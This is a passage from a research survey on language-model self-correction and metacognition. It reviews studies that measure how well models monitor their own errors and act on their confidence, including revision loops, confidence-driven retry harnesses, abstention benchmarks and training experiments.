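Llama 3.1 8B on the mathematics problems and Llama 3.1 70B on the passages each corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The 8B model's accuracy rose 25.5 points from 17.4%, even though it changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. The 70B model's accuracy fell 1.1 points from 89.3%, even though it changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. The 70B model began with more than eight right answers for every wrong one, so revision could help only if it corrected wrong answers at over eight times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. The 8B model's initial score is unusually low for such problems, so its second call may have partly made up for a poor first one, as in Self-Refine's writing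 task.

Zhang also gave 11 models the same passages and first answers with five different revision prompts. All five prompts lowered average accuracy, and those that pushed harder for a change added more errors than corrections. Such a prompt changes how readily the model revises its answers without giving it better information about which ones are wrong.

The program's default rule can also determine the result. OLMo 3 7B solved 533 of 1,319 mathematics problems both before and after revision. The model had written "KEEP" for 869 answers, and the program kept another 432 by default. Without these counts, a reader could mistake the unchanged score for corrections and new errors cancelling out.

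Another option is to make the second call only when a revision is predicted to help. Zhang fitted classifiers that make this prediction from features of the first answer, such as confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the passages, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers that the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while revising only the selected answers left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory, because it can't be confirmed from the surviving records that the classifiers were tested on questions independent of those used to fit them.

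Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found more consistent gains on tasks they chose because a second look might help. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. A second call raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. None of the five models changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On expert-level questions, where checking is harder, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong.

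On a reasoning test, gains were larger on subtasks whose answers two other models had judged easy to check (rank correlation 0.65). This fits the view that self-correction depends on the quality of monitoring. But Stav and colleagues did not compare the second call with an independent second attempt, so some of the gain may come just from trying again.

Stronger models may benefit less. The two Gemini Pro models improved only slightly on most tasks, perhaps because they had few errors left to correct or had already corrected themselves while reasoning. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, whose errors are deeper.

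### Meta-R1: advice during a solution

*Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to check a solution while the first is still writing it, whereas the loops above wait for a finished answer. The first model, called the object level, is a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 or 32 billion parameters. The second, called the meta level, is a general Qwen2.5 model with only 1.5 or 3 billion.

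Before the solver starts, the small model lists what the problem gives, what it asks for and which constraints apply, and rates the problem as easy, medium or hard. The program uses the rating to choose a reasoning style and a length limit. The solver then writes in chunks of five paragraphs, and the program counts keywords in each chunk. It orders a check in two situations:

- Keywords are frequent. More than 6 "factual" keywords per 1,000 tokens, such as "assume", "therefore" and "=", trigger a check for mathematical errors. More than 3 "thinking" keywords per 1,000 tokens, such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", trigger a check for loops, stalls and needless changes of strategy.
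- Too much time has passed. If more than five chunks go by without a check, the program orders both kinds.

If the small model finds an error, it describes it and makes a suggestion. The program then sets the probability of each token of this advice to 1, so the solver has to write the advice and continue from there. When the solution reaches its length limit, the program inserts a statement that the thinking is finished, and the solver gives its answer.

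The keyword counts are a crude form of monitoring. Four factual keywords or two thinking keywords in a 500-token chunk are enough to trigger a check, and equals signs, which count as keywords, are common in ordinary mathematics. The counts therefore probably serve more to schedule regular checks than to detect problems, which leaves most of the monitoring to the small model.

With the 3-billion-parameter meta level, average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 84.0% to 87.0% for the smaller solver and from 87.4% to 89.5% for the larger one. Across all four pairs of models, average output fell by 24% to 33%. With the smaller solver and the smallest meta level, removing the checks during the solution lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on grade-school problems and 0.7 points on competition problems. Removing them also shortened the solutions slightly, so the savings in output came from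 the planning and the length limits.

It is less clear that accurate monitoring produced the gain. Replacing the 3-billion-parameter meta level with a 7-billion one did not improve the smaller solver's accuracy. Dong and colleagues don't report how often the warnings were right, and they don't compare the advice with an uninformative interruption. In Theron's experiments, inserting low confidence ratings after an error led models to correct more solutions, even though the ratings did not identify the mistake. Some of Meta-R1's gain could likewise come from warnings that prompt corrections without identifying the mistake.

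### Self-ratings from nine models

*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* describes a loop that relies on the solver's own ratings. The researchers, at the University of California, San Diego, first tested whether such ratings were good enough to guide one.

Nine models attempted 100 problems involving text, code and images. Before attempting each problem, the model rated from 0 to 1 how strongly it felt that it knew the answer, under instructions not to calculate anything. After answering, it rated its confidence in its answer.

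The rating after solving had an AUROC of at least 0.60 in all nine models, and 0.87 in GPT-OSS. The rating before solving reached 0.60 in seven models but only 0.53 in Gemma 4, close to guessing. Some of these figures are uncertain because the models solved so few problems. Trinity, for example, solved 4 out of 100.

Calibration was much worse. The researchers required an expected calibration error of at most 0.15, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 met this standard on both ratings. Five models had errors above 0.4 on both ratings.

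A model that used its uncertainty to decide how hard to work might reason for longer on problems where its confidence rating was low. The researchers compared the 30% of problems with the lowest ratings to the 30% with the highest and found no consistent pattern across models. Several open models wrote more when they were confident. The Claude models often wrote less when confident, which may be a sign of control that doesn't show up in the average over nine models. Length is an imperfect measure of control, because a model that considers a problem hopeless might sensibly stop early.

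### A control rule for Claude Sonnet 4.6

The researchers then built a *harness*, a program that uses the ratings to control the loop. They fitted a classifier to estimate the probability that an answer is right from Sonnet's two ratings, using the 100 problems as training data and the correctness of each answer as the label. Although they chose this classifier from 134 candidates, it separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than the rating after solving did alone (AUROC 0.757 compared with 0.745), so it is mainly useful as a rule for acting on the ratings.

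On a new problem, Sonnet gives its first rating, solves the problem and rates its answer. If the classifier accepts the answer, the harness stops. Otherwise, it prompts Sonnet to try again, up to four attempts in total. If there are several attempts, a new call to the model selects one.

On a question about the present-day Vietnamese province where the Ming general Mu Sheng suffered his first major defeat, Sonnet's rating was 0.30 before its first attempt and 0.18 after it, and the harness used all four attempts. They produced four different provinces. A vote would have tied, but the final call selected the right answer, Nam Dinh. On an easy programming exercise, the rating rose from 0.30 before solving to 0.99 afterwards, and the harness stopped after one attempt.

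The main test used 1,859 expert-level, programming and visual questions, none of them among the 100 used for fitting. The table compares the harness with other ways of using extra computation. *Budget forcing* adds a word such as "Wait" when the model would otherwise finish early.

| Method | Accuracy | At least one attempt right | Average attempts | Cost per question (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
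| Single attempt | 48.3% | – | 1.0 | 0.29 |
| Self-Refine | 52.4% | 56.6% | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Budget forcing | 51.5% | 51.5% | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Four attempts, reward model selects | 49.8% | 60.5% | 4.0 | 1.32 |
| Four attempts, language model combines them | 53.7% | 60.5% | 4.0 | 1.42 |
| Harness | 56.9% | 62.2% | 2.4 | 0.78 |

The harness had the highest accuracy at a little over half the cost of the four-attempt methods. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 60.0% on the expert questions, from 74.3% to 84.3% on programming and from 36.1% to 41.1% on the visual questions. However, the costs are only roughly comparable. On the expert questions, for example, Self-Refine averaged 1.7 attempts but supposedly cost less than a single ordinary attempt.

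Accuracy improved most on problems where Sonnet had been least confident. It rose from 16% to 42% on problems with low ratings after the first attempt and from 36% to 55% on those with medium ratings, but fell slightly, from 67% to 64%, on those with high ratings. This fits Zhang's formula, because a second attempt is more likely to help, and less likely to ruin a correct answer, when the first answer is probably wrong, and the ratings are useful for identifying those problems.

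### What each call gets to see

When the harness prompts Sonnet for another attempt, it includes the earlier answers, their ratings and a short reason for each rating, along with an instruction to try a different method. It leaves out the earlier reasoning because a model that reads a faulty derivation may follow it again. In a smaller test on 100 questions, the standard harness scored 47%. Including the full earlier reasoning lowered the score to 40%, and including nothing from earlier attempts lowered it to 45%.

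For the final selection, the harness shows the model the answers and reasoning in random order and hides the ratings. The model has to choose an existing attempt, because the researchers found that a model allowed to combine attempts often produced a new wrong answer. They hide the ratings because these vary much more between problems (standard deviation 0.27) than between attempts at the same problem (typically 0.05). In the smaller test, choosing the highest-rated attempt scored 44%, the same as a single attempt.

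The rating may therefore mostly reflect how hard the problem is for Sonnet, and give little information about whether a particular attempt went wrong. That is enough to decide which problems deserve more work, but it only weakly meets the third test for a meta level, which requires assessing the particular process under way.

It is also unclear from the smaller test how much of the gain comes from acting on the ratings. Retrying at random, with the same average number of attempts, scored 45.7%, 1.3 points below the harness. With 100 questions, the harness's 95% confidence interval ran from 37% to 57%, so the test could not detect a modest difference. The evidence is clearer for the decisions to stop. When the harness stopped after one attempt, the answer was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when the program stopped at random.

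Like Reflexion, the harness relies on correct answers. Reflexion's program checked the model's answer to the current question, whereas the harness uses the answers to 100 other problems to estimate how reliable Sonnet's ratings are. It therefore receives no hint about the answer to a new question.

Sonnet supplied a usable monitoring signal, but the researchers supplied the rule for acting on it, the limit of four attempts, and the instruction to change method. They ran the full harness only on Sonnet, whose ratings were the best, and a model with poorer ratings might gain less. The experiment also doesn't show whether Sonnet could apply such a rule itself. To test that, researchers could describe the rule in the prompt, let Sonnet decide after each attempt whether to continue, and compare its decisions with the classifier's.

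## Monitoring without control and control without monitoring

When a model gives a wrong answer it could have withheld, it may have missed the error, or it may have had a signal of the error and answered anyway. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* attributes the failure to control. Theron found the opposite pattern, in which models acted on low confidence ratings inserted into their text but rarely lowered their own ratings after an error. Each pattern would be a *dissociation*, a case in which monitoring and control vary independently. To establish a dissociation, researchers have to measure both monitoring and control in the same model.

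### Keeping and withdrawing answers

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, also by Cacioli, contains 524 questions in six tasks. Five tasks cover learning invented words, judging claims, social reasoning, attention and comparing quantities. After each answer, the model chooses whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it is correct. In the sixth task, which has 72 questions, the model first chooses whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Cacioli gave every question once to each of 20 models.

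The main measure is the withdrawal difference:

$$P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{wrong answer}) - P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{right answer}).$$

Suppose a model gets 80 answers right and 20 wrong, then withdraws 4 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. It has withdrawn 50% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, a difference of 45 percentage points. Of the 86 answers it keeps, 76 are right, so its accuracy rises from 80% to 88%.

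The difference between the withdrawal rates for wrong and right answers also depends on how readily a model withdraws answers. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a model with equally good monitoring that withdraws only 0.5% of its right answers will withdraw about 18% of its wrong ones. The difference is only 17 points, and the model keeps 96% of its answers.

Cacioli describes three profiles: keeping at least 95% of answers regardless of accuracy, keeping at most 10%, and withdrawing selectively, with a difference of at least 15 points. Five models kept nearly everything, four of them from Google's Gemini family. Only DeepSeek R1 withdrew nearly everything. Eight models withdrew selectively, and the other six fit no profile.

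| Model | Profile | Withdrawal difference (points) | Answered directly in the sixth task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kept nearly everything | −1.0 | At least 97% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Withdrew nearly everything | – | At most 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Selective | +39.4 | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Selective | +27.9 | 98.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Selective | +31.6 | 84.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | +10.9 | 36.1% |

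### Other explanations for the profiles

Cacioli interprets keeping nearly every answer as consistent with monitoring without control. But a model would also keep every answer if it had no signal of its errors, or if it had a signal but no reason to act on it. The second explanation is possible because the battery's sample questions mention no penalty for keeping a wrong answer.

A separate measure of monitoring could distinguish these cases, and the task on judging claims includes confidence ratings. On that task, GLM-5 had a withdrawal difference of zero but scored 0.94 out of 1 for agreement between confidence and accuracy. This looks like monitoring without control, although a model that was usually right and always confident would probably score well too.

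DeepSeek R1's withdrawals are also hard to interpret because its accuracy was 100% on four of the first five tasks, so it had no errors to withdraw selectively on those tasks. Cacioli treats R1 as an anomaly, perhaps caused by caution that arises during its long reasoning, rather than as a standard case of control without monitoring.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 selectively withdrew wrong answers but almost never asked for help before answering. Withdrawing an answer is an act of control, so these withdrawals show monitoring and control working together, even though the pattern looks like a better example of a dissociation. The contrast is between a decision made after answering and one made before, when the model has less information.

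Answering directly was also usually the better choice. A correct answer with a hint earned at most half credit, so a model with more than a 50% chance of being right should answer without one. Sonnet's score of 0.91 on this task matches 65 right answers in 71 direct attempts, plus one right answer with a hint. Even if it had predicted all six errors and used hints to correct them, its score would have risen by only 0.04.

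Across the 20 models, the correlation between the withdrawal difference and the share of direct answers was 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.57. Cacioli acknowledges that 20 models are too few to establish independence and relies more on individual examples. The comparison is also limited because the share of direct answers measures how often a model requests help, not whether it does so on the right questions.

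Some withdrawal differences also depend on very few errors. Sonnet's ranged from 8 points on learning invented words to 93 on comparing quantities, where its accuracy implies only 2 wrong answers out of 88. The 93 points would be consistent with Sonnet withdrawing both wrong answers and 6 of the 86 right ones. If it had kept one of the two wrong answers, its average would have dropped from 39.4 to about 29.4, and its rank from first to fourth. With one run per question, chance could easily cause a change that large. Moving the profile cut-offs by 5 points also reclassifies 9 or 10 of the 20 models, and GLM-5, at 14.6 points, just missed the selective profile.

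### Confidence and decisions in the same models

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used RiskEval to compare ten models' decisions to answer or abstain with their own confidence ratings. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned none, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. On the hardest set of questions, average confidence under high penalties ranged from 51% to 94%, yet the models still answered almost everything. Neither abstention nor the confidence ratings changed much with the penalty. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made little difference.

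This is good evidence of a failure of control, because the models' decisions conflicted with their own ratings, whether or not those ratings were accurate. The evidence that the models were monitoring well is weaker. Expected calibration error on the hardest questions was between 0.47 and 0.85, mostly because the models were far too confident. Applying the correct threshold to their ratings raised every model's score, but all ten still scored below the zero that a model would get by never answering. The scores may have improved because the models answered less often, even if the ratings were little help in identifying right answers.

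A model can also respond to its confidence and ignore the stakes. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models that could either answer a multiple-choice question or consult an expert. A right answer earned 1 point from either source, but consulting the expert deducted points. At the largest deduction, 1.5 points, even a correct expert answer left the model with −0.5, while its own wrong answer would have earned 0. The models still consulted the expert on 20.8% to 94.1% of questions.

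Yet all seven models consulted the expert more often on questions where their confidence, measured in a separate prompt, was lower. This fits the evidence in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that confidence influences abstention. The models hardly used information about the alternative. When help was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased consultation by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from −4.3 to +5.6. Control therefore has at least two parts that can fail separately: responding to confidence and responding to costs and benefits.

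You et al. switched off reasoning, which may have made the models look worse. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked models to predict human decisions, such as loan approvals, and then either act on the prediction or refer it to a person. They told the models how accurate a prediction based on the available information would be. For GPT-5-mini, stating the cost of errors and allowing more reasoning together raised the share of correct decisions to act or refer from 65% to 87%. Neither change alone raised it above 76%.

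DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also estimated what eight models believed about their own accuracy. They measured how often each model referred cases at different stated accuracies and when no accuracy was stated. If a model referred 30% of cases when no accuracy was stated, and also 30% when the stated accuracy was 85%, they inferred that the model believed itself to be 85% accurate. These self-estimates were largely unrelated to the stated accuracy at which a model referred half its cases. GPT-5-mini, for example, had a realistic average self-estimate of 80% but referred half its cases at a stated accuracy of only 53%. This resembles a dissociation between monitoring and control, but the researchers calculated the self-estimates from the models' decisions, so anything else that made a model refer more cases would also look like lower confidence.

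### MIRROR: giving models their own scores

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether models act better when given information about their own abilities. Wang measured the accuracy of 16 models in eight subject areas, then gave them tasks that each combined two areas. The *confident failure rate* is the share of task parts in a model's weaker areas that the model attempted alone and got wrong.

| Condition | Confident failure rate |
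|---|---|
| No information | 0.600 |
| The model sees its own scores | 0.605 |
| The model sees its scores and an instruction to act on them | 0.514 |
| An outside program decides, using the scores | 0.143 |

Wang concludes that the bottleneck is control, and Upreti and colleagues also interpret the results as monitoring without control. Supplying the scores makes poor self-knowledge a less likely explanation. But a model's average score in a subject is weak evidence about a particular question, and a model can know that it is weak in chemistry without knowing how serious an error would be. The explicit instruction significantly reduced failures.

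The program made the decisions, so the large drop in the last row isn't evidence about the models' own control. The drop is also partly due to how the rate is defined. A task that the program hands off to someone else can't count as a confident failure, so a program that handed off everything would have a rate of zero. About 39% of the tasks it handed off did not need to be. With a helper that was right only half the time, overall success rose from 37.3% to 47.5%, a much smaller improvement than the drop in confident failures.

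MIRROR's measures of monitoring are also weak. The "MIRROR gap", which Wang treats as overconfidence, is the difference in accuracy between two ways of asking the questions, and it leaves out how much the models wagered. Wang combines it with the failure rate as

$$\text{gap} - (1 - \text{failure rate}),$$

and takes negative values to mean that a model knows better than it acts. For any given gap, however, a model that never failed would get the most negative value.

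In a separate experiment, You and colleagues tested a program that chose between a model's answer and an expert's. It raised scores by 0.180 to 0.273 points per question. A version that ignored the model's confidence in each answer and used only its average accuracy did just as well. An outside program can therefore improve decisions without relying on the model to monitor individual answers.

### Training one half

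Training allows a more direct test, because researchers can try to change either monitoring or control and check whether the other changes too. You et al. trained three models in three ways to decide when to consult the expert. On new questions, *regret*, the expected points lost through poor choices, fell by 59% to 87%. Accuracy without help changed by at most 1 percentage point, and expected calibration error by at most 0.034.

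Control therefore improved while calibration stayed about the same. But calibration is only part of monitoring, and these figures don't measure discrimination. The models also may not have learned the full rule, since training made their choices less consistent across combinations of expert accuracy and cost that gave the same expected score. One model's regret fell by 51% even when it trained with a single fixed waiting cost, so some of the improvement may reflect a general change in how often it asked for help.

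DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju provide a clearer example of a model that learned a rule for acting on confidence without learning to assess its confidence reliably. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to read a stated accuracy, calculate the expected cost of an error and decide whether to act. It then made almost perfect decisions, even on a type of task absent from its training. When they removed the stated accuracy, the model made up its own figures and its decisions were right only about 84% of the time.

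*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that training models to predict their own accuracy raised the correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73. Some of this increase may come from measuring confidence with a probe after training instead of asking for a verbal rating.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) comes closer to testing whether such training also improves decisions. Confidence training raised the AUROC of an agent's early predictions about which tasks it would complete from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, though only one version's gain was statistically significant. Triage, or sorting tasks for different treatment, did not improve significantly. This result is consistent with training that improves monitoring but not decisions, but the gain in monitoring may have been too small to improve triage detectably.

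Training can also change a model's calibration without improving its discrimination, meaning its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) compared two ways of training GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence. Adjusting the training targets to match the model's actual accuracy lowered calibration error by 0.27 but did not improve discrimination. If such a model answered only when its confidence passed a fixed threshold, the training would change how many answers it withheld without changing the threshold or its discrimination.

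Moon trained monitoring and control in separate copies of the same model. In the Qwen2.5-7B tests, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 3. The untrained model averaged −0.054 points per question. Training the decision to abstain raised the average to 0.088, while training the stated confidence and applying an outside threshold raised it to 0.074. Moon ran each approach only once on this model. Confidence training failed on OLMo 3 7B, where two of three trained versions gave nearly every answer a confidence of 29%.

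### A design for a double dissociation

A single dissociation can be misleading, because one of the two tests may just be harder or less sensitive. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a *double dissociation*, in which one injury impairs ability A but not B, and another impairs B but not A. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists monitoring and control as separate abilities, with confidence calibration under monitoring and error correction under control. Separate tests are a start, but a double dissociation also requires two interventions on the same model:

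1. Ask questions without an option to abstain, and record the model's answers and confidence.
2. Ask them again with an option to abstain and a stated threshold. Vary the threshold, and count how often the decisions match the rule applied to the recorded confidence.
3. Disturb the confidence signal, for example by replacing the activations that carry it, and repeat both measurements.
4. Restore the signal, disturb the rule, for example by training the model to ignore the threshold, and repeat both measurements again.

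With invented figures, a clear result might look like this:

| Condition | AUROC of confidence | Decisions that match the rule | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.85 | 90% | 88% |
| Signal disturbed | 0.55 | 90% | 81% |
| Rule disturbed | 0.85 | 55% | 81% |

Accuracy alone can't identify the problem, since both disturbances lower it equally (last column). In the second row, the researchers would have to compare the model's decisions with confidence ratings recorded under the same disturbance. If the ratings became useless but the model still withheld mainly wrong answers, its decisions would have to depend on some other signal.

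The model's accuracy when it must answer should stay the same throughout. If it changes, the disturbance may have damaged the object level. Researchers would also need to run the usual comparison with random changes to the activations, repeat the runs, test several models, and include enough wrong answers that one decision can't change the result.

Monitoring and control can pass this test even if they are closely linked in normal use. Koriat and Goldsmith's deceptive questions met half of it in people, since they disturbed the confidence signal but barely changed the rule. In language models, the training used by You and colleagues could be the way to change the rule. Researchers would also need to disturb the confidence signal in the same models and check that they still follow the rule.
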